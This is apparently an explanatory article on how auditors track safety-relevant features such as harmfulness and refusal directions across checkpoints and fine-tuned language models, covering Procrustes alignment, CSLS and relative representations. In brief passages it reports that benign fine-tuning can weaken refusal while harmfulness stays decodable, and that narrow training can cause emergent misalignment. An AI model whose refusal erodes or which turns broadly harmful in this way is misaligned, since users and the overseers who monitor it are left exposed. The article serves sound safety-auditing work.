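# Tracking Safety-Relevant Features Across Checkpoints and Fine-Tuned Models with Embedding Alignment

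## Features, checkpoints and the problem of comparing them

Feature tracking means following one internal property of a language model, such as the way it represents a harmful request, while further training changes the model. It is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. A finished base model, which can do little more than continue a text, usually goes through more training to become a chat assistant or a reasoning model. Each resulting model is a fine-tune of the base, and a base and all its descendants form a lineage.

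Suppose an auditor runs a few hundred prompts, some harmful and some harmless, through Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B. She records the model's internal activations on each and finds a direction that separates the two groups, which lets her score any new request with a single multiplication. Within months two successors arrive. One is Meta's own chat version, and the other is a reasoning model that the company DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 samples curated with its stronger R1 model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines this situation. Building a new classifier for every release would mean collecting labelled prompts, extracting activations and fitting the classifier each time. Reusing the old classifier avoids this work, but it depends on what Tsatsos calls the preserved-representation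 assumption, that the successor keeps the base model's representation of harmfulness closely enough for the old classifier to still work.

The same worry applies to any comparison of a model with its predecessor, which researchers call model diffing. According to LessWrong's *Model Diffing*, the term comes from an analogy with software, where engineers review only the changes since the last version. The analogy makes the task sound a little too easy, because a direction inside a neural network has no label like a line number to identify it after the model changes.

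### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it computes a vector of numbers, the activation. In Llama-3.1-8B an activation has 4,096 entries. Most work on feature tracking uses activations from the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out normalisation, as

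$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attention moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer writes there stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Single entries of these vectors seldom have a clean meaning. One neuron will often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, so researchers look for directions instead. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions,

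$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its strength on input $x$. The projection $\phi_i^\top h(x)$ then gives an estimate of that strength. It is only an estimate, because models seem to hold many more features than they have dimensions. The directions cannot all be at right angles, and a projection onto one of them picks up a little of its neighbours. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation and list counterexamples, among them concepts that lie along curved surfaces. A feature, then, is a property of the input or of the model's state that a direction represents at least roughly.

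The way to find a feature direction with the least compute is to subtract one mean activation from another. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compute a harmfulness direction by subtracting the mean activation over harmless instructions from the mean over harmful ones, both taken at the last token of the instruction. They obtain a separate refusal direction from the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn. Harmfulness and refusal are therefore separate features, and an auditor who meant to track harmfulness but recorded activations a few tokens too late would track refusal instead.

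### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property from activations. It scores an activation $x$ as $w \cdot x + b$, where training sets the weight vector $w$ and the offset $b$. As Tsatsos points out, the score depends only on the component of $x$ along $w$, and movement in any perpendicular direction leaves it unchanged. Fine-tuning can therefore alter a great deal without affecting the score, which makes probes tolerant, but a dangerous new feature perpendicular to $w$ would not affect the score either.

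High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. To check for this, Barez and colleagues describe training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the real probe's. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene by erasing the direction from the activation, or adding more of it, and checking whether the output changes.

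The auditor needs labels before she can train a probe, so she can only look for what she already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The encoder computes a list of strengths $z$ from the activation $h$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

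In the standard version $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

a reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength, with $\lambda$ fixing the trade-off. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of dictionary entry $i$, and $z_i$ is how strongly the entry fires. Designers usually hold the columns at length one. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink every $z_i$ and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser. Another design drops the penalty and simply keeps the $k$ largest strengths.

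With 4,096 dimensions and an expansion factor of eight, the dictionary has 32,768 entries, called latents. Each latent is a candidate feature. A person or an automated pipeline still has to read the texts that activate it, guess which concept it represents and test that guess.

Tracking is awkward because latents are numbered arbitrarily, so latent 812 in one dictionary has no connection with latent 812 in another. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models learn to turn internal states into words, uses a crosscoder rather than a separate SAE for each checkpoint, because dictionaries with different random starting points learn partly different features and matching them is error-prone. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with one set of latents for all checkpoints and a separate decoder for each.

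### Why two spaces can differ by a rotation

Linguists faced this problem earlier, in a simpler setting. A word embedding assigns each word a vector, learned from the words that often appear near it, so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) studied how word meanings change by training a separate embedding on books from each decade across two centuries. A word's vector in one decade could not be compared directly with its vector in the next, because separately trained embeddings may differ by an arbitrary orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection).

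A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose "cat" is at (1, 0) and "dog" is at (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is 0.8. Rotating the whole space by 90 degrees moves "cat" to (0, 1) and "dog" to (−0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is still 0.8, and all other angles and distances within the space are also unchanged. Yet the cosine between the old and new "cat" vectors is 0, which at face value would mean that the word had lost its meaning entirely. In general, an orthogonal matrix $Q$ preserves dot products because $Q^\top Q = I$, so $(Qu)\cdot(Qv) = u^\top Q^\top Q\,v = u \cdot v$. The usual remedy is orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation or reflection that brings one set of vectors closest to another.

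Rotation is in fact the mild form of the trouble. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, note that common embedding methods learn a matrix of word vectors $V$ and a matrix of context vectors $U$, and that the training objective depends only on the product $UV$. For any invertible matrix $C$,

$$(UC^{-1})(CV) = UV,$$

so $CV$ fits the text exactly as well as $V$. Most such matrices stretch or shear the space and change the cosines too. In 300 dimensions, the size Hamilton and colleagues used for their dense embeddings, an invertible matrix has 90,000 free parameters and a rotation has 44,850. Take away one more for overall scale, and 45,149 remain that alter similarities between words without altering the fit. A constraint on $V$ during training can remove this freedom and leave only rotations.

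Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have a similar symmetry. Every component that reads from the residual stream or writes to it does so through a full matrix. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that one can therefore transform the stream, build the compensating transformation into those matrices, and get the same function in different coordinates. *SliceGPT* (2024) states this as a theorem for orthogonal $Q$ in networks with RMSNorm, a common kind of normalisation. Rotating a vector does not change its length, so it does not interfere with normalising by length. Two models could therefore give the same output on every prompt even if their residual streams had no coordinates in common.

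Independently trained models could still differ by more than a permitted rotation. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect that, for a large family of models, training in the limit of unlimited data and computation leads to the same representations up to a linear transformation. For models that predict the next token, the result covers the last layer before the output. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the theory to intermediate layers. They prove that if two trained models agree in their outputs, their inner representations agree up to a rigid transformation plus an error. The error grows with how much the later layers stretch or squeeze distances, and is zero if those layers preserve distances perfectly. The researchers concede that the distance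 condition is hard to test in practice, and no real training run reaches the limit of infinite data. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) goes further and hypothesizes that trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, but its evidence comes from small models.

In large transformers, a few entries of the residual stream reach twenty times the size of any other, which would not be expected if the coordinates were wholly arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues ruled out normalisation and rounding error as causes and provisionally attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each weight's update separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. Training therefore favours some axes, but that alone does not determine which feature ends up on which axis in the next run.

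### Three cases of comparison

How much of this matters depends on how the two models are related. The auditor's case is the easiest because a fine-tune begins as an exact copy of its base, with the same width, layers and tokeniser, so every coordinate initially means the same thing in both models. Rotating the entire space would leave the training loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't push the model towards a rotation. Individual features may still move, but it makes sense here to subtract one model's activations from the other's, coordinate by coordinate, or to apply a probe trained on the base directly to the fine-tune.

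Checkpoints far apart in a single pretraining run are harder to compare. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares copies of Pythia-1B, a research model with public checkpoints, after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of text. The later copies develop from the earlier ones, so their coordinates probably carry over to some extent, but the earliest copy has formed few of the features that anyone would want to track. Barez and colleagues warn that different checkpoints may have different bases, in which case a feature at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* extends its hypothesis to checkpoints from a single run, but researchers need to measure whether a rotation accounts for most of the difference in each run.

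Models from different training runs share no history. If they have the same architecture but different random initialisations, a direction found in one can be used in the other only after estimating a map between their activation spaces. This requires anchor pairs, which are items known to correspond, such as the two models' activations on the same texts. If the architectures differ, a rotation may not be possible, because rotations only map between spaces of the same dimension. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, for example, while Llama's have 4,096. When the tokenisers differ, token positions don't line up either.

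### Four kinds of change

If the coordinates are comparable but the auditor's score has dropped on the new model, the feature may have moved, so that its direction $\phi$ has changed, or it may have weakened, with the same direction but smaller values of $\alpha(x)$. A frozen detector can give the same reading in both cases. If a feature turns by an angle $\theta$ and nothing else changes, its projection onto the old direction shrinks to $\cos\theta$ of its former size, which is 87 per cent at 30 degrees, half at 60 and zero at 90. Halving the feature's strength therefore gives the same reading as a 60-degree turn. To tell them apart, the auditor has to find the direction again in the new model and compare both its angle and its strength with the old ones. Researchers call either change between two checkpoints "drift".

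A feature can also keep its direction and strength while later layers use it differently. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned on innocuous data may still represent a request as harmful but refuse it less often. The auditor's score would look normal throughout. She could detect the change only by also tracking the refusal direction, or by intervening on the harmfulness direction and measuring the effect on the model's answer.

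Finally, a feature may appear for the first time. Auditors would most like to catch this event, but it is the hardest to establish because they must show that the earlier model had no such feature. Current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a new feature from one that the base model had in a rotated position, so a dictionary can list a latent as exclusive to the fine-tuned model in either case. Barez and colleagues advise treating every supposedly exclusive feature as a hypothesis. An old probe helps little because its $w$ was chosen before the new feature existed.

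### Capabilities and dispositions

The auditor wants to know whether any of these changes has made the model more dangerous. The danger can come from a change in the model's capabilities, meaning what it can do, or in its dispositions, also called propensities, meaning what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes this distinction in nearly the same words. An example in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) shows why neither can substitute for the other: a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks than its skills alone would suggest. According to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to examine their models' propensities as well as their capabilities when they look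 for sources of systemic risk.

Fine-tuning can change a model's dispositions without changing its capabilities, or the reverse. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task produces broad harmful behaviour. This is a change in disposition, and the model may have learned nothing new. Refusal is also a disposition, and Zhao and colleagues found a direction for it. The ability to write a working exploit, by contrast, probably depends on a long chain of computation and may not correspond to any single direction. Barez and colleagues add that a capability can persist while different components take over the same algorithm, so the disappearance of a familiar latent is weak evidence that the model has lost an ability. Behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but can't prove it absent. Even if the auditor's harmful-request direction carries over perfectly, it indicates how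 the model represents the request and doesn't directly measure whether the model could or would carry it out.

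## How to compute a map between two embedding spaces

The auditor's direction is a list of 4,096 numbers. To use it in a model with different coordinates, she needs a map from one activation space to the other. The standard method comes from machine translation. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained separate word embeddings for English and Spanish and found that the words for numbers and animals were arranged similarly in both. They fitted a matrix to a small dictionary of known translations. To translate any other word, they multiplied its vector by the matrix and looked up the closest vector in the other language. Researchers have since refined the details, but an auditor comparing two models would still centre and normalise the vectors, choose anchor pairs, fit the map, and retrieve nearest neighbours.

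### Preparing the vectors

Centring means subtracting from every vector the mean of its own space. Two clouds of points can have the same shape but lie at different distances from the origin, and a rotation can't remove that offset because it leaves the origin where it is. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), which moves a classifier from one network onto another's activations, centres each network by its own mean and then corrects the classifier's offset. For a probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$, moved by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ from a space with mean $\mu_X$ to one with mean $\mu_Y$, the correction is

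$$w' = Qw, \qquad b' = b + w\cdot\mu_X - w'\cdot\mu_Y.$$

If the auditor forgot the second formula, her probe would still rank prompts in the same order, but its threshold would be wrong.

Centring alone doesn't align two embedding spaces. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez et al., 2025) gives an example with two points at $(1, -\varepsilon)$ and $(1, \varepsilon)$ in one space and at $(-\varepsilon, 1)$ and $(\varepsilon, 1)$ in the other. After centring, the first pair lies on the vertical axis and the second on the horizontal, so matching points are at right angles. Swapping the axes of one space aligns them perfectly.

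Normalising divides each vector by its length, so that dot products equal cosines and long vectors no longer dominate the fit. In language models, a few entries in the residual stream are much larger than the rest. Normalising doesn't change their relative size, so a fit that minimises squared error may still mostly match those entries. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) points out that length can also carry information, such as how confident a model is about a feature. An auditor should therefore keep the original lengths to measure whether a feature has weakened.

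### The least-squares map

For anchors, Mikolov and colleagues took the 5,000 most frequent words of the source language and translated them with Google Translate. They kept the next 1,000 words for testing. If $x_i$ is the vector of an anchor word and $y_i$ the vector of its translation, the map is the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2.$$

The two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions. The best English-to-Spanish map on the smaller of two datasets went from 800 dimensions to 200. With embeddings trained on several billion words of news, the nearest Spanish vector was the correct translation for 53 per cent of the test words, and the correct translation was among the nearest five for 75 per cent. The first figure understates the map's quality because synonyms counted as errors.

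This map can easily overfit because it has so many free parameters. Between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions, $W$ has 16.8 million entries. If there are fewer anchors than dimensions and the anchor vectors are linearly independent, some $W$ fits every pair exactly, even if the pairs are shuffled at random. A good fit on the anchors is therefore no evidence of a real correspondence. *SuperAI* (2026), a study of merging abilities from different models, handles this by fitting each map on one set of anchors and scoring it on a separate set.

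### Orthogonal Procrustes

Restricting $W$ to rotations and reflections removes about half of the freedom. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the anchor vectors, the problem becomes

$$Q^{*} = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert QX - Y \rVert_F,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It has an exact solution, which the psychometrician Peter Schönemann published in 1966. Expanding the square gives

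$$\lVert QX - Y\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q X Y^\top),$$

because $Q$ doesn't change the length of any column of $X$. Only the last term depends on $Q$, so the task is to make the trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes $YX^\top$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, with $U$ and $V$ orthogonal and $\Sigma$ diagonal with non-negative entries $\sigma_i$. The trace then equals $\sum_i \sigma_i\,(U^\top Q V)_{ii}$. No diagonal entry of an orthogonal matrix can exceed one, so the sum is largest when $U^\top Q V$ is the identity, which gives

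$$Q^{*} = UV^\top.$$

*Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample et al., 2017) explains why the orthogonality constraint helps. An orthogonal map leaves dot products unchanged, so it preserves what the embedding had learned about similarity. An unconstrained map can stretch or flatten the source space wherever that lowers the error on the anchors.

Maystre and colleagues compared orthogonal and unconstrained maps in text retrieval, using one of seven embedding models for the documents and another for the queries. The unconstrained map always has the lower error on the data used to fit it, but the orthogonal map gave better search results in most combinations, particularly when the query model was the stronger one. When the query model was weaker, the unconstrained map sometimes won, probably because the query model's geometry was less worth preserving.

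The constraint also seems to make maps only slightly less effective inside language models. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, computed for each word the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They fitted maps between models on 6,000 words, then steered the receiving model's output by adding the mapped directions of 300 other words to its activations. A rotation achieved 92 per cent of the steering effect of the best linear map. For models of unequal width, they let the rotation act only on the subspace the two models share, while Maystre and colleagues pad the shorter vectors with zeros.

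### A rotation of 30 degrees

Take the same "cat" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0.8, 0.6) as before, in the embedding of an early decade, and suppose that the embedding of a later decade is the same space turned by 30 degrees. "Cat" is now at (0.87, 0.50) and "dog" at (0.39, 0.92). With these two words as anchors, and leaving out centring to keep the numbers simple,

$$YX^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.18 & 0.24 \\ 1.24 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sigma_1 = 1.8,\ \ \sigma_2 = 0.2, \qquad UV^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.87 & -0.50 \\ 0.50 & 0.87 \end{pmatrix}.$$

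The last matrix is the rotation by 30 degrees. The singular values depend only on how the anchors spread out in the plane, and the solution discards them. A third word, "wolf", was not an anchor and has the early vector (0.6, 0.8). The map takes it to (0.12, 0.99). If "wolf" has that vector in the later embedding, its meaning has not changed relative to the anchors. Otherwise, the angle between the mapped vector and the later vector measures its drift.

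The later space also contains "podcast", a word that exists only in that decade, at (0.92, −0.39). To look for its predecessor, the auditor turns it back by 30 degrees with $Q^\top$ and gets (0.6, −0.8), an ordinary position in the early space. Its cosine is 0.6 with "cat", 0 with "dog" and −0.28 with "wolf", so its nearest neighbour is "cat". The search returns a word even when the early space has no counterpart, because the map assigns a position to every vector and some word is always nearest to it.

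One remedy is to reject matches with a low cosine, but this can also reject words that have a correct translation. When Mikolov and colleagues skipped every word whose best cosine on their English–Spanish map was below 0.6, accuracy rose from 53 to 71 per cent, and 54 per cent of the test words were left. A cut-off of 0.7 would catch "podcast" in the example, but in their experiment it left only 17 per cent of the words, and nearly all of the rejected ones had a correct translation somewhere in the Spanish vocabulary. So the lack of a close neighbour is weak evidence that a feature is new.

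A false anchor distorts the estimated map more than a vector with no partner does. Pairing "podcast" with an early word at (0.99, 0.12) would have reduced the estimated rotation from 30 degrees to about 11. "Cat" and "dog" would then each appear to have drifted by 19 degrees, though neither has moved.

### Hubs and the CSLS correction

Nearest-neighbour search has another fault, which a two-dimensional example can't show. In high-dimensional spaces, some vectors, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of many others, while some are not the nearest neighbour of any. An auditor who matches features by cosine similarity alone might therefore find that dozens of them seem to have turned into the same one.

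Conneau and colleagues correct for this with cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which lowers the score of any vector that lies close to everything. Let $r_T(Wx)$ be the average cosine between a mapped source vector and its $K$ nearest target vectors, and $r_S(y)$ the average cosine between a target vector and its $K$ nearest mapped source vectors. Then

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(Wx, y) = 2\cos(Wx, y) - r_T(Wx) - r_S(y).$$

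Suppose a mapped vector has cosine 0.70 with a hub and 0.65 with a more isolated vector, and that the averages $r_S$ are 0.65 for the hub and 0.40 for the isolated vector. Before subtracting $r_T$, the hub's score is 1.40 − 0.65 = 0.75 and the isolated vector's is 1.30 − 0.40 = 0.90. Since $r_T$ is the same for both, the isolated vector has the higher final score. The $r_T$ term matters when searching from a target vector to the possible sources.

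With the same Procrustes map, replacing cosine similarity with CSLS raised accuracy from 77.4 to 81.4 per cent for English–Spanish and from 22.1 to 29.3 per cent for English–Esperanto. The results were practically the same for $K$ = 5, 10 and 50. CSLS makes matches more reliable, but the search still returns the top-scoring candidate even when a vector has no partner.

### Finding anchors without a dictionary

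Procrustes is easy because someone has already supplied the pairs. Without them, the problem is to find a rotation and a pairing together. Ramírez, Dangovski and colleagues (2020), in *On a Novel Application of Wasserstein-Procrustes for Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Learning*, write it, with vectors as rows, as

$$\min_{P,\,W}\ \lVert XW - PY \rVert^2,$$

where $W$ is orthogonal and $P$ is a permutation that reorders the target items. Each half is solvable given the other, so one can alternate between them, but from a poor start the procedure easily settles on a wrong pairing that neither step can improve.

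Conneau and colleagues obtain a good start by adversarial training. They train a small network, the discriminator, to classify whether a vector is a mapped source word or a real target word, and at the same time they train $W$ to make the discriminator fail. If no classifier can separate the two clouds, they overlap, and if their shapes are distinctive enough, they should overlap in the right orientation. After each update of $W$ a small correction,

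$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\,(WW^\top)W, \qquad \beta = 0.01,$$

keeps it close to orthogonal.

The second stage, refinement, uses this rough map to find anchors. The researchers take frequent words, whose vectors are more reliable because training has updated them more often, and keep only the pairs in which each word is the other's nearest neighbour under CSLS. They then solve Procrustes on those pairs. For English–Spanish, the adversarial map with plain cosine search reached 69.8 per cent. Refinement and CSLS together raised this to 81.7 per cent, slightly above the 81.4 per cent from a 5,000-word dictionary. For English–Russian, the dictionary did better, at 51.7 per cent against 44.0.

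Hoshen and Wolf (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation*, object that adversarial training is slow and sensitive to its settings. They first match the main axes of variation of the two clouds, then improve the pairing step by step. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, question whether methods without anchors are needed. Words with the same spelling in both languages are easy to collect, and using them as anchors gave 28 per cent accuracy for English–Finnish, where the adversarial method failed almost completely. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) still uses the adversarial approach, applying it to modern text embeddings and adding a requirement that a vector translated there and back should return to its starting point.

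### Describing points by their similarities

One can also avoid fitting a map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, replace each vector by the list of its similarities to a fixed set of anchors,

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(x, a_1),\ \cos(x, a_2),\ \dots,\ \cos(x, a_m)\big).$$

Each model computes the list with its own vectors for the same anchors. Two models that differ only by a rotation, reflection or uniform rescaling produce identical lists. Shifting the whole space changes the lists, which is another reason to centre first. In the example above, with "cat" and "dog" as anchors, the list for "wolf" is (0.60, 0.96) in both decades, and the list for "podcast" is (0.6, 0).

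The researchers tested this on two English word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, using about 20,000 shared words and 300 random anchors. The average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 with relative representations. With relative representations, a word's nearest neighbour in the other embedding was usually the same word.

The plain version does badly on language models. Svendsen and colleagues ran 3,300 simple sentences through GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma models and checked how often a test sentence's list in one model was closest to the same sentence's list in another. With random anchors and cosines the rate was below 2 per cent for every pair but one, which reached 10. They blame the shape of transformer activation spaces, which stretch much further in some directions than in others. Their version learns better anchors, each a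 weighted average of many data points, and replaces the cosine by

$$s(x,a) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the model's own activations. With both changes the rate rose to between 82 and 96 per cent.

When following a feature through training, though, this gain makes drift harder to detect, because the method ignores more kinds of difference. In its exact form, the new similarity is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation of the space. Doubling the strength of one feature on every input is such a transformation, so if fine-tuning did this, the lists would stay exactly the same.

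### What is free with language models

An auditor can run the same text through both models and record an activation from each. Each text gives her an anchor pair, with no work beyond the computation. Linguists needed dictionaries to pair English words with Spanish ones, since the two languages don't share a vocabulary.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this with chat models of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They recorded the activation at the last token of each text, so it didn't matter that the models split text into tokens differently, and fitted a linear map plus an offset in each direction on neutral sentences. They then moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment from one model to another. A direction used for steering is a displacement, so it goes forward through the map, $\delta_B = M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A$. A probe turns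 an activation into a score. To use it in model B, one translates B's activation back into A's space and scores it there, which amounts to moving the probe by the transpose of the reverse map:

$$w_B = M_{B\to A}^\top\, w_A.$$

If the map is a rotation $Q$, the reverse map is $Q^\top$, and the probe and steering rules both give $Qw_A$. For other maps the rules differ, and an auditor who moves a probe by the steering rule gets the wrong vector. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. Steering directions kept less of their effect in 11 of the 12 model pairs, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the researchers' criteria.

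Tokens can also serve as ready-made anchors when two models' vocabularies overlap. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a least-squares map between the vectors that models use to score each possible next token. It then uses this map to steer the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with directions from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions.

With many models, one can align each to a common average instead of to every other model. Kementchedjhieva, Ruder and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing Procrustes Analysis for Better Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, alternate between rotating every space towards the current average and recomputing the average. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, did the same with language models from four families. Given one of 300 new texts as represented in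 one model, they could pick out the same text in the others between 55 and 97 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 0.3 per cent by guessing. The method would suit a long series of checkpoints, but recognising a text is a fairly easy test, and a map could pass it while misplacing the direction an auditor cares about.

Anchors are easy to obtain, but their number matters. In experiments by Maystre and colleagues, with embeddings of at most 1,024 dimensions, results stopped improving at roughly 10,000 texts. A hundred texts span at most 100 of the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama activation, and the data do not constrain the map outside that span. Neutral text may have a milder form of the same problem, because it varies little along a direction such as harmfulness.

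The latents of two sparse autoencoders are not paired in advance, so an auditor has to match them, and some may have no counterpart. A map between activation spaces doesn't solve this problem. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses a linear map to move probes and steering vectors between models, but the sparse autoencoders it transferred needed further training before they worked in the new model.

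### The identity map as a baseline

Within a lineage, the identity matrix is a simpler candidate than any fitted map because it leaves the embeddings unchanged. It is exactly right at the start of fine-tuning, and its usefulness depends on how much error builds up by the end. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) cites earlier work in which the inputs to each layer stayed consistent throughout fine-tuning, and on that basis uses the original model's activations in place of those produced during fine-tuning.

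Maystre and colleagues compared two ways of retraining embeddings for film recommendation, where companies retrain them every month. Some new versions started from the old vectors and were used without a map. Others started from scratch and needed a fitted map, either Procrustes or least-squares. A genre classifier trained on the old vectors worked better on the versions that started from those vectors than on the versions that started from scratch, whichever map was used. Procrustes did best for finding similar films. The embeddings had only eight dimensions. The researchers also didn't fit a map to the versions that started from the old vectors, so the experiment doesn't show how much a map would have helped there.

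An auditor can run the missing comparison on her own models. The identity is itself an orthogonal matrix, so Procrustes can never do worse than the identity on the anchors, and only the error on held-out texts is informative. She should subtract the means in both cases, or the fitted map may win merely because the whole cloud has shifted. She can also make the identity the default, by minimising

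$$\lVert QX - Y\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\lVert Q - I\rVert_F^2$$

over orthogonal $Q$. The solution is the same as before, with $YX^\top + \lambda I$ in place of $YX^\top$, and directions that the anchors don't cover stay roughly where they were. If the identity does about as well as the fitted map on new texts, she has no reason to rotate her old direction. If the fitted map clearly wins, the activations have moved in a coordinated way, which could be a harmless change of coordinates or a real change in many features at once.

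### When a good rotation must exist

Whether any rotation can align two spaces depends on how far they agree about similarity. Maystre and colleagues proved a precise version of this. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the vectors of the same $N$ items in two spaces of dimension $D$. If the tables of all pairwise dot products are close, $\lVert X^\top X - Y^\top Y\rVert_F \le \varepsilon$, then

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert QX - Y\rVert_F \le (2D)^{1/4}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

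If the root-mean-square difference between the two spaces' dot products is at most $\delta$, the best rotation leaves a mean squared distance of at most $\sqrt{2D}\,\delta$ between matching vectors. The theorem requires paired items and equal dimensions, though padding the shorter vectors with zeros can make the dimensions equal. It does not require centring, and the averaged bound doesn't grow with the number of items. The proof compares the matrix square roots of the two dot-product tables, which are close when the tables are close. No smaller bound holds in general, because some pairs of spaces reach this one exactly.

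The guarantee is weak for large models. With vectors of length one, some orthogonal map always achieves a mean squared distance of 2 or less, since if $Q$ does worse, $-Q$ does better. In 4,096 dimensions $\sqrt{2D}$ is about 90, so the bound improves on 2 only if $\delta$ is below 0.022. Even two unrelated sets of random unit vectors have a $\delta$ of about that size. In practice, the distances were well below the bound for all 21 pairs of text embedding models that the researchers measured.

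The guarantee is also an average over items, and a dangerous feature may be active on very few of them. If one prompt in a thousand moved to the opposite side of the space and the others stayed in place, the mean squared distance would be at most 0.004, and the alignment would look almost perfect by that measure.

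## When word embedding spaces can be aligned and when they cannot

The theorem from Maystre and colleagues requires any two items to have nearly the same dot product in both spaces. Researchers on word embeddings use a looser condition, near-isomorphism, which means that the two spaces have nearly the same shape, so a linear (usually orthogonal) map can match them. After early success with English and Spanish, many of them assumed this held for other language pairs too. From 2018 onwards, several groups tested the assumption and found that it often fails, but they disagreed about the cause. The cause matters to an auditor because too little training could spoil a comparison of two checkpoints just as it spoils one of two languages, whereas a missing dictionary doesn't matter if she can run the same text through both models.

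### Measuring whether two spaces have the same shape

Søgaard and colleagues turn each embedding into a graph by linking words to their nearest neighbours. For ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, they checked whether the two graphs had exactly the same pattern of links. Only one sample passed, so they needed a measure with degrees. Let $A$ be the matrix that records which words have a link, and $D$ the diagonal matrix that counts each word's links. The eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, $L = D - A$, summarise its overall structure. With the eigenvalues of the two graphs sorted from the largest down, the measure is

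$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\lambda_{1i} - \lambda_{2i})^2.$$

To choose $k$, they count how many of the largest eigenvalues make up 90 per cent of each graph's total and take the smaller count.

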